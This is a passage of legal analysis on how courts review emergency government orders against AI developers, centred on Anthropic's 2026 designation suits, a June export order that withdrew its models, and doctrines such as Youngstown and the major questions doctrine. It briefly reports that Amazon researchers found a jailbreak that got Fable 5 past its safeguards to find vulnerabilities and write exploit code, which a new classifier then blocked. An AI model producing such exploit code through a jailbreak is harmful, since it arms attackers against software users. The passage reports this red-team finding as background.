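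*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981) involved something closer to a modern safety order. Congress had told federal inspectors to stop a mining operation immediately if it endangered the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. The Court upheld the scheme because the statute gave inspectors reasonably specific criteria and mine operators prompt review. An operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and the order expired after 30 days unless the government held a hearing.

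More recent cases depend on whether warning the target would defeat the measure's purpose. The Ninth Circuit accepted in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012) that the government could freeze a suspected terrorist group's assets without notice, because the group might move the money. In *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, the D.C. Circuit required advance notice and access to the unclassified evidence for a company the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Lin, who ruled nine days later, saw no reason to give Anthropic less protection.

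### An order to withdraw a model

Suppose a regulator finds a public model giving users working instructions for a dangerous pathogen, and orders the company to withdraw the model within the hour. The company could lose a great deal, and the regulator's tests may be wrong. But every hour of delay could let more people get the instructions, so a court applying *Mathews* would probably allow the order to take effect before a hearing. The court might still expect the regulator to share its unclassified test results that day, because the company's engineers could check them quickly.

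The result could change if the regulator feared only what the company's next model might do. If the release were two months away, officials would have time to send the company their evidence and read its reply. But the *Al Haramain* exception might apply if the company planned to publish the model's weights, because once warned, it could publish them early, and no court could recall the copies.

*Cold Storage* and *Hodel* help the government in the pathogen case, but each depended on a condition. The city in *Cold Storage* relied on a legislative judgment about unfit food, and an official using a broad emergency statute may have no comparable judgment about AI models to rely on. *Hodel* depended on the quick review that Congress had provided. A hearing within 30 days would have been useless to Anthropic in June, when the export restrictions lasted only eighteen days, and a decision on temporary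 relief within five days would have helped much more.

A rule requiring a hearing before every withdrawal order would be hard to defend. Existing cases support a narrower rule, under which officials who order a withdrawal without a prior hearing must show why they could not wait and must hear the company promptly afterward.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The D.C. Circuit upheld Hegseth's other designation on 25 September, four weeks after Lin's judgment. The cases overlapped heavily but were not the same.

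| Point | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | § 3252: "an adversary" may "subvert" a system | § 4713: "any person" may "manipulate" a product |
| Measures | Government-wide ban, contractor boycott and designation | Exclusion from the Department's supply chain |
| Evidence | The Department's file, plus sworn statements and emails | The Department's reasons, including its June refusal to reconsider |
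| Standard of review | Deferential, but needing a concrete reason to suspect sabotage | "More deference" on security assessments |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful, with no urgency shown | Lawful or harmless |
| Motive | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |

The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference between the rulings. The D.C. Circuit read "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive, but it would have had more trouble calling Anthropic an "adversary". Lin also reviewed broader measures than the D.C. Circuit did, including a boycott that the government admitted had no statutory basis. Once she had found the boycott indefensible, it was easier to doubt the motive for the other measures.

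The courts directly disagreed about why Hegseth acted, even though he dated both designations 3 March and relied on the same dispute for each. The D.C. Circuit treated the rejected contract term as a complete explanation. Lin thought the government had undercut that explanation by saying it would have distrusted Anthropic whatever the contract said. Her reasoning is more persuasive on this point, although the memorandum contains some support for both motives.

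The courts also drew different conclusions from similar facts about the technology. The D.C. Circuit considered Anthropic's ability to build restrictions into future models a risk in itself. Lin gave more weight to the Department's power to test a model and decline to install it. The government had cited Claude's refusal of requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but she noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. How much a judge already trusts the Department probably matters most here, because tests can miss a hidden flaw and nobody had evidence of one.

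The results on notice were the opposite of what the statutes would suggest. Section 3252 does not require a hearing in advance, so Lin had to find the requirement in the Constitution. Section 4713 normally does require one, but the D.C. Circuit relied on Hegseth's later refusal to change his mind. In *Hesai*, a panel of the same court had declined to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference.

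The Ninth Circuit may eventually rule on the dispute. The parties had paused the appeal from the March injunction to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling, and Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the August judgment too. Lin's ruling does not bind other courts because it is a trial judge's decision, but the D.C. Circuit's decision binds the federal trial judges in Washington, where many challenges to federal agencies begin.

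## The case that companies bargain instead of suing

In June 2026, while both of its designation suits were pending, an order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers. The company complied that evening and did not sue. Supporters of the third view expect most emergency measures to go this way. A company facing criminal penalties obeys at once, then negotiates with officials who may also buy its products and regulate its next model. If they reach an agreement, there is no dispute left for a court to decide.

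Most of the people making this argument are practising lawyers. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) set it out most fully, arguing that the threat of criminal penalties had made a supposedly voluntary system of AI oversight "coercive in practice". The two lawyers who wrote it had represented a customer that sued over the June order, so they had an interest in portraying the government's conduct as arbitrary. Another law firm, Mayer Brown, described the government's tools as "directives and negotiations" in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and offered to help clients deal with officials.

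### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Prompted this way, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

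At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a private notice that one company now needs an export licence for a stated transaction. The Commerce Department has regularly used such letters to restrict semiconductor sales to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Lutnick's letter was far broader, requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States.

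Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane, and shut both models down for everyone.

Anthropic complied with the directive but objected publicly. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases of the most advanced models. But it also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

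Officials described the events differently. The administration said that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also acknowledged that it had not gone through interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reported. A challenger could have asked a judge to examine that evaluation and consider whether officials had acted too hastily. Anthropic instead tried to satisfy the officials who had issued the order.

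### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Eleven days later Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked the technique Amazon had found in more than 99% of cases. The company's own tests also supported its original objection, because every model it tried, including several much less capable ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic said government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If it reported their opinion of the old safeguards accurately,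 it is hard to see why the models had to go offline.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government, according to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic published a more detailed list of its own:

- early access for government testers to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
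- prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint security research;
- work with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard.

Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lawyers at Spencer Fane called the result "a leash, not a pardon", because Lutnick set no criteria for using that power and promised no procedure. In August a group of senators asked the administration how a company could challenge such a restriction or have it reconsidered.

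It is hard to tell how much the government gained from the order. Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, and it described the commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to give officials early access to their models (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026), though none of them had received a comparable order. Anthropic might therefore have offered much of this anyway. The new classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, which hurt Anthropic's customers, who had no part in the negotiations.

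The order may have mattered more to Anthropic's competitors than to Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to approved customers, at the government's request. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for sharing models before release. President Trump had set up that process on 2 June in an executive order, which explicitly said it did not create mandatory licensing. A company that follows the process because it fears a letter like the one Anthropic received has no order to challenge in court.

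### The customer that sued

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Legion built its product on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint and argued that it could never recover competitive ground lost during the suspension, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

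Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers economic measures against foreign threats. It also relied on the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion asked the court to vacate the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction.

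Legion probably had a better claim to standing than a customer with only American users would have had, because Lutnick's order itself barred Anthropic from serving Legion's Canadian developers without a licence. The APA claim was weaker because of the exemption for export controls. The argument that Commerce had exceeded its powers was more promising, since the department had never before treated access to an AI model as an export.

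Anthropic was not a party to the case. When reporters asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". A company close to a deal has little reason to help a customer challenge the official it is negotiating with, even if it agrees with the customer's legal argument.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about more than Legion because any company building on American AI could face the same disruption, but Legion had its access back. Anthropic's talks with the government were well advanced when Legion sued, so the lawsuit probably did little to end the controls.

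### How withdrawal ends a case

The order Legion had asked a judge to cancel no longer existed, and Legion could not keep the case going by claiming damages under the APA. In June, another judge in Washington, Richard Leon, had likewise denied as moot a request to block a proposed $1.8 billion "Anti-Weaponization Fund" after the Justice Department said it had abandoned the plan, according to NTD's *Judge Says Challenge to ‘Anti-Weaponization Fund’ Is Moot as DOJ Backs Away* (2026).

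Legion could have tried to continue its lawsuit under *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). In that case, the government removed a man from the No Fly List while he was suing over it, and told the court it would not put him back based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the case was not moot, because the government had not shown that it would not do the same thing again. Lutnick had expressly kept the power to reimpose his controls, so government lawyers would have found it hard to promise that the dispute was over.

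Even so, winning that argument would only have kept the case open. Legion could hardly have obtained a preliminary injunction without an order that was still harming it, and it would have had to pay lawyers for months for a ruling that brought its business no immediate benefit. A plaintiff may also drop a federal case without the judge's permission if the government has not yet filed an answer or a motion for summary judgment. The government can therefore avoid an unfavourable precedent by withdrawing an order at the right moment, provided the plaintiff cares more about its product than about setting a precedent.

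### The White House Accord

The government has also obtained commitments without issuing an order. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with President Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

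Anthropic signed the Accord four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the company's designation. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", so he, at least, seems to have wanted stronger rules. This makes the Accord weaker evidence of pressure than the June order. The companies may have signed because the terms were light and they already accepted most of them.

A voluntary agreement is very difficult to challenge in court. It has no legal consequences, so it would probably not count as final agency action, and a company that signed willingly has suffered no injury. But courts can intervene if officials use threats to get cooperation. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A distributor stopped selling the books, but their publishers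 sued and won. An AI developer's customer could try a similar argument after the developer gives in to pressure. However, *Bantam Books* concerned speech, and the customer would first have to show that the First Amendment protected what it had lost.

### Why Anthropic sued in March and not in June

The threat of criminal penalties explains why Anthropic obeyed the June order but not why it stayed out of court, since a company can obey an order and challenge it the same day.

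Part of the explanation is what the government wanted. In February, Hegseth demanded that Anthropic give up usage limits the company regarded as matters of principle. In June, officials were worried about a jailbreak, which Anthropic's engineers could train a classifier to block.

In June, Anthropic also had more to lose from waiting. The designation had left most of its customers unaffected, but the export order shut down a model that the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public weeks earlier, which gave it another reason to end the uncertainty quickly.

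The June order would also have been harder to challenge. Trump and Hegseth had insulted Anthropic in public, which gave the company evidence of retaliation. Lutnick wrote privately and gave no reasons. Just Security noted that some observers suspected the administration was targeting Anthropic again, but the company would have needed proof.

Parties with strong cases sometimes bargain too. In 2025 President Trump issued executive orders against several large law firms, restricting their access to federal buildings and threatening their clients' government contracts. Four firms sued, and each won in the trial court. Nine others made deals with the administration, promising a total of about $940 million in free legal work, and eight of them did so before any order had named them. These firms knew how to sue and had strong claims, yet most preferred a deal. This supports the third view better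 than Anthropic's single negotiation does, although law firms may be unusually afraid of losing clients.

Court rulings can still influence negotiations that never reach a judge. In a 1979 article on divorce, *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser argued that couples settle on terms that reflect what each expects a court to order if they fail to agree. When Anthropic met Commerce officials in June, it had already won a preliminary injunction against the same administration, so its threat to sue was credible even if nobody mentioned it. Since September, officials negotiating with an AI company have also been able to point to the D.C. Circuit's ruling, which gives the company a reason to accept worse terms.

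## Presidential orders without a statute

The terms an AI company can negotiate depend partly on whether a court would uphold an emergency order against it. Officials usually cite a statute for such an order, but a president acting quickly may not find one that fits. The only other possible source of authority is the Constitution.

### The steel seizure

The leading case on such orders is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, steelworkers and steel companies failed to agree on a new contract, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. A few hours before the deadline, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman told Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later that it could reject his action,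 but Congress did nothing.

Congress had already given presidents other ways to deal with the problem. Truman could have seized a plant that refused to fill compulsory government orders, or acquired the mills through condemnation, the legal process for taking property for public use. According to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, he could also have sent the strikers back to work for 80 days under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, but Congress had passed that law over his veto. While debating the law, Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed emergency seizures.

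Government lawyers admitted that Truman had not met the conditions of either statute that allowed him to take property. They called the seizure procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. Instead, they claimed that he had an "inherent power" to prevent a national catastrophe.

The Court ruled 6–3 for the companies. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. He found no statute that authorised the seizure. He reasoned that the president's military command did not extend to labour disputes at home, and that the duty to carry out the laws did not include making them. Black did not dispute that a strike would be dangerous, and he accepted that Congress could have authorised the seizure.

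### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson joined Black's opinion but also wrote his own, which later courts have relied on more. Jackson had advised President Franklin Roosevelt as attorney general, and he thought a president's power depended on what Congress had done about the same subject:

1. **With Congress.** If Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, the president has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate. A challenger will usually lose.
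2. **Congress silent.** The president has only his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may share authority. Jackson expected the result to depend more on events than on abstract theory.
3. **Against Congress.** The president has only his own powers, minus any that Congress has over the subject. He can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

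Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had set out procedures for such cases and Truman had used none of them.

Justice William Rehnquist loosened Jackson's scheme in the Supreme Court's *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free the American hostages in Tehran, the United States had agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. An engineering company sued to preserve its claim that Iran owed it about $3.4 million for work on a planned nuclear plant. The Court found that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) authorized the president to transfer frozen Iranian assets, but not to suspend the lawsuits.

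The Court upheld the suspension anyway. Congress had passed related laws giving presidents wide discretion, and for decades it had accepted their settlements of claims against foreign governments, including at least ten since 1952. Rehnquist described the categories as points along a spectrum. He added that Congress's failure to authorise something did not imply disapproval, especially in foreign policy and national security. But he stressed that the decision was narrow.

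In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not order state courts to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican nationals they had convicted. An international court had ruled that the United States violated the prisoners' rights. The Court agreed that Bush had compelling reasons for the order, including good relations with other countries, but held that he still needed a source of authority. The long history of presidents settling foreign claims did not provide it, because presidents had no history of giving orders to state courts.

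### What declaring an emergency adds

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares a national emergency can use only the emergency powers in the statutes he specifies, and each statute has its own conditions. A president who declared an emergency over AI without naming a statute would therefore gain no authority over developers. Molly Nixon (2025), in *Our national non-emergencies, or A Panegyric to Orwell*, cited a count of 137 powers that a declaration can make available. One allows the president, after some further findings, to shut down radio stations. Truman's seizure order also cited a national emergency, which he had proclaimed in December 1950.

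Nixon, writing for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates against broad executive power, counted 51 emergencies in force in March 2025, the oldest dating from 1979. Congress originally reserved the power to end an emergency by a vote of both houses, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision made such provisions unenforceable. Congress now needs a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Because emergencies are easy to declare and hard to end, the wording of the statutes they activate is usually the more important limit on the president.

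### When exceeding a statute is not a constitutional violation

The Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that a president does not necessarily violate the Constitution when he does something no statute allows. The challengers wanted to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, and argued that officials had broken the procedures in the law on closing military bases. The Court ruled against them. It distinguished *Youngstown*, which might suggest the opposite rule, because the government in that case had claimed no statutory authority and the dispute was only about the Constitution.

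This can leave a president better off citing a weak statute than citing none. If he cites nothing, a company can bring a constitutional claim like the steel companies'. If he cites a law that almost fits, government lawyers can call the dispute statutory and ask the judge to dismiss the constitutional claim. Notice & Comment criticised three D.C. Circuit panels for accepting a broad version of this argument within two months, after courts had read *Dalton* narrowly for decades. All three were motions panels, which handle urgent requests, so a company seeking quick relief from an emergency order could face the same argument.

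The company could still bring an ultra vires claim based on the statute, but the Supreme Court has made these claims harder to win too. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), Texas and a private business challenged a federal licence for a nuclear waste site. Neither qualified to use the ordinary review procedure, so they argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had acted ultra vires. The Court rejected the claim, 6–3, and set out two strict conditions. First, the agency must have acted entirely beyond its powers and contrary to a "specific prohibition" in a statute. Second, the claim is unavailable if Congress has provided another adequate route to court or has barred all other routes.

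The Court took its standard from *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), in which a labour board had put professional and other employees in one bargaining unit without the vote the law required. Few AI disputes will involve such a clear violation. Quoting an earlier decision, the Court compared these claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. The Court's ruling concerned an agency, but *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025) reported that at least two legal experts thought the ruling could also protect presidential actions.

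### Why Anthropic lost its separation-of-powers claim

Anthropic lost one claim under *Dalton* in August 2026, in a case it otherwise mostly won. It argued that President Trump had no statutory or constitutional basis for telling every agency to stop using its technology. Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the argument in about a page of a 59-page ruling. Anthropic had cited four procurement statutes, but only as examples, and did not claim that Trump had violated any of them. It had also mentioned Congress's control of federal spending. Lin held that these passing references were not enough.

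Lin required Anthropic to show that Trump clearly lacked authority, whereas in *Youngstown* the government had to show where the president's power came from. The burdens differed partly because Trump was telling his own subordinates which software to use, and supervising agencies is an ordinary part of a president's job, while Truman was taking over private businesses. A president who stopped companies from training models would, like Truman, be commanding private businesses, so Anthropic's loss is weak evidence that such an order would survive.

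Anthropic obtained much the same relief under section 558 of the APA, which forbids agencies to impose sanctions or issue orders except as the law authorises. Lin found that agencies had violated it by carrying out Trump's instruction, because the instruction violated the First and Fifth Amendments. But a company with no evidence of retaliation and no complaint about its hearing might have to rely solely on the argument that the government lacked legal authority.

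### A 30-day halt on training

Suppose a president learns that several developers are about to train models that could help design biological weapons. He orders every developer in the country to pause for 30 days all training runs above a stated amount of computing.

If the president cites no statute and Congress has passed nothing on the subject, the order falls into Jackson's second category. The companies would argue that deciding who may train a model, and at what scale, is lawmaking. Government lawyers could respond that a short pause is much milder than a seizure. That might help them when a judge weighs the hardships, but Black objected that the president had made the rule, and that objection applies to mild rules too. The companies would have the better case. The president also couldn't threaten them with criminal penalties, because only Congress can create a federal crime.

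However, a court might never decide the question. Coenen and Sullivan's *The Elusive Zone of Twilight* describes how judges avoid ruling on the second category, for example by dismissing cases on procedural grounds. A court could easily do this with an order that expires after 30 days.

The president could declare an emergency and cite IEEPA, which allows him to block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. That might cover a training run for a foreign customer, but it is much harder to apply to an American company training its own model on its own chips. The president could rely on *Dames & Moore* to argue that a closely related law is enough, but he would have no history of similar orders to point to. In February 2026, the Supreme Court also rejected an attempt to find a tariff power in IEEPA (*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*).

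An order citing IEEPA would have only slightly more legal basis than one citing no statute, but the companies would probably have to sue differently. *Dalton* would weaken their constitutional claim, so they would do better to sue the agency enforcing the halt under the APA and argue that the agency had exceeded its authority under IEEPA. If the president instead cited a law exempt from APA review, such as the Export Control Reform Act, the companies might need to show under *NRC v. Texas* that the halt violated a specific statutory prohibition.

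In the last version, Congress has debated a power to halt training, rejected it and instead passed a law requiring developers to test and report on their models. This closely resembles the history of Taft-Hartley, and the order would fall into Jackson's third category. The law would be stronger evidence than the rejected proposal, because it would show that Congress had considered the problem and chosen another solution. Legislators vote against a bill for many reasons, and the proposal would not count as a "specific prohibition" because it never became law.

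Presidents rarely win in the third category. One exception is *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court upheld a president's refusal to follow a law on how passports should describe Jerusalem, holding that only the president can recognise foreign governments and their territory. Presidents have no comparable tradition of exclusive control over research by American companies.

### Foreign affairs and self-defence

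The government's best reply is that a dangerous training run may be part of a foreign attack, which a president can repel without waiting for Congress. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court upheld President Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, which he had ordered before Congress met. Even Nixon accepts that a president may repel an invasion if Congress cannot meet in time. Jackson would also have given a president the "widest latitude" to use force against the outside world for the country's security.

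Le argues in *Major Questions in Crisis Governance* that legislation will always lag behind crises. This gives the government some support, though she is defending agencies that act under emergency statutes, not presidents who act without one. In his *Youngstown* dissent, Chief Justice Fred Vinson complained that the majority's approach would leave a president powerless just when the need to act was greatest. The government could also distinguish *Youngstown* by pointing out that Truman had other legal options, while a president may have none against dangerous training runs if Congress has passed no law on them.

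This reply would be strong if a foreign intelligence service had taken over an American data centre and was using it to train a model for an attack. Stopping that run would look like defence against the intruder, and few judges would order the government to let it continue. The reply would be much weaker if the government halted every developer, because most would have no connection to the attack.

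*Youngstown* is a serious obstacle even when the danger is real. Truman lost even though American troops were fighting in Korea and the companies did not contradict the secretary of defence's sworn evidence that a strike would immediately cut weapons production. Jackson thought it "sinister and alarming" that a president might gain power over domestic affairs by sending troops abroad. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* raises a historical objection based on Julian Mortenson's argument that "the executive Power" originally meant the power to carry out laws, and did not include a king's leftover prerogatives.

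The self-defence argument also weakens with time. A president might justify stopping a run overnight because Congress could not act before morning. By the end of a 30-day halt, Congress would have had weeks to consider the matter. The president could not safely treat its silence as consent, because Congress was also silent about the seizure of the steel mills and the Supreme Court still ruled against it.

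## How courts read emergency statutes after Chevron

Most emergency orders cite a statute, so the dispute is usually about what the statute means. Until 2024, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, which gave the government an advantage.

### What Loper Bright changed

The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), a case brought by herring fishing companies. A federal agency had required the companies to pay for observers on their boats, and the statute did not clearly settle who should pay. The Court held that the APA requires judges to decide questions of law themselves. A judge must now look for the best reading of a statute and cannot accept an agency's reading just because it is reasonable.

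The government kept some advantages. Congress can still give an agency discretion expressly, for instance by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate". Emergency statutes contain many such words. The judge then decides how far the discretion extends and whether the agency used it sensibly, but does not choose the policy. Courts also defer to agencies on facts, so *Loper Bright* gives a company little help in arguing that a jailbreak is harmless.

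The Court added that an agency's reading deserves respect if the agency adopted it when the law was new and has kept to it since. This can favour a company when officials abandon a long-held view in a hurry.

### Pandemic powers and the major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency or president claiming a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Courts reason that Congress does not usually grant such a large power in vague wording. Three of the leading cases arose from measures during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the government lost each 6–3.

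| Case | Power claimed | Text relied on |
|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) banned evictions in most of the country | Power to make rules "necessary to prevent" the spread of communicable diseases |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | The workplace safety agency, OSHA, required 84 million workers to be vaccinated or tested weekly | Power to issue emergency standards under a law on "safe and healthful working conditions" |
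| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | The education secretary cancelled about $430 billion of student debt | Power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules in a national emergency |

In each case, the statute's words could have covered the measure if read alone. But the CDC's statute also listed measures such as fumigation and pest extermination, which suggested to the Court that Congress meant a narrower kind of rule. The Court asked whether the CDC's reading would also let the agency order free grocery deliveries to the sick. In the vaccine case, the Court distinguished between dangers caused by work and everyday dangers that people also face at work. It accepted that OSHA could protect laboratory researchers who handled the virus.

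In the student loan case, the Court rejected the government's argument that courts should read an emergency statute broadly because its whole point is to let officials respond to unforeseen events.

The government did win one such case, on the same day it lost *NFIB v. OSHA*. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Court voted 5–4 to allow a vaccine requirement for staff at hospitals and other facilities that take federal health funding. The statute mentioned patients' health and safety, not vaccines, but the health department already set detailed conditions for those facilities, including rules on infection control. An emergency order about AI likewise has a better chance of surviving in court if it comes from an agency that already supervises the activity. An agency that stretches a workplace or disease statute to cover AI models in general will probably lose.

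### The tariff ruling

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

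All six justices in the majority agreed that IEEPA's text does not authorize tariffs. The Act uses nine verbs to describe what the president may do, including "block", "regulate" and "prohibit", and none of them concerns raising money. The government could not name another statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA's wording also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional. In almost fifty years, no president had used the Act to impose a tariff.

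Only three of the six also relied on the major questions doctrine: Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Gorsuch accused the doctrine's critics of inconsistency because they had read equally broad words in the government's favour in the pandemic cases. He and Barrett also disagreed about what the doctrine is. According to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), Gorsuch defended it as a safeguard for the separation of powers, while Barrett regarded it as ordinary reading in context.

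Roberts rejected any special treatment for emergency statutes under the major questions doctrine, writing, "There is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine." He expected Congress to speak clearly if it meant to give away so much power, because an emergency can last for decades and can be a pretext for taking power from Congress.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He argued that tariffs were a well-known way of regulating imports when Congress passed IEEPA in 1977, and that President Nixon had imposed them under the same wording in an earlier law. He also argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, because the Court had never applied it there and Congress often writes foreign affairs statutes in general terms to give presidents flexibility.

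Roberts's answer on foreign affairs was fairly narrow. He reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose peacetime tariffs, and he left open what rule should apply to other powers that affect foreign relations.

### What lower courts must follow

Lower courts must follow the parts of Roberts's opinion that six justices joined, including the holding that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. His passages on emergency statutes and foreign affairs had only three votes, so they are not binding. Arnold & Porter therefore overstated the rejection of an emergency exception by calling it a "holding". But *Biden v. Nebraska* does bind lower courts, and a majority in that case had already rejected a very similar argument.

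It is still unclear whether the major questions doctrine applies to foreign affairs. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, considered the doctrine's future far from settled. The votes suggest that much will depend on how closely an order appears tied to foreign affairs. In a dispute over exports, the government could hope that Kavanaugh's exception applies. If a president stopped American companies from training models at home, the government would find that exception hard to invoke, and the three dissenters had all joined earlier rulings that applied the doctrine to domestic measures.

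The majority's way of reading the text may help AI companies as much as the doctrine does. "Regulate" has a very broad dictionary meaning, but six justices narrowed it by looking at the surrounding verbs and at how presidents had used the Act. Judge Henderson read "manipulate" in much the same way in her dissent on Anthropic's designation.

### The statutes behind the June export order

Lutnick's 12 June letter to Anthropic cited two provisions, as Mayer Brown explained. Either provision could support the order by itself if it applied.

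The first was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It expressly allows Commerce to impose "interim controls" by informing one person that an export needs a licence, so Congress clearly approved of quick, private letters. But the power covers only technology that the government has identified under an earlier part of the section. According to the text on govinfo, this identification requires a process involving several departments and a public comment period. Officials must also consider how the technology is developing abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would work.

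Commerce had skipped interagency review for the June order, but it could reply that it had already identified the technology in November 2018, when it asked for public comment on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI. But asking for comments on a whole field is very different from identifying a model like Fable 5. The statute also requires the secretary to consider which countries the United States restricts and who is likely to use the technology, and Lutnick's order treated a Canadian lawyer and a Chinese intelligence officer alike. Anthropic would probably have had the better argument on this provision.

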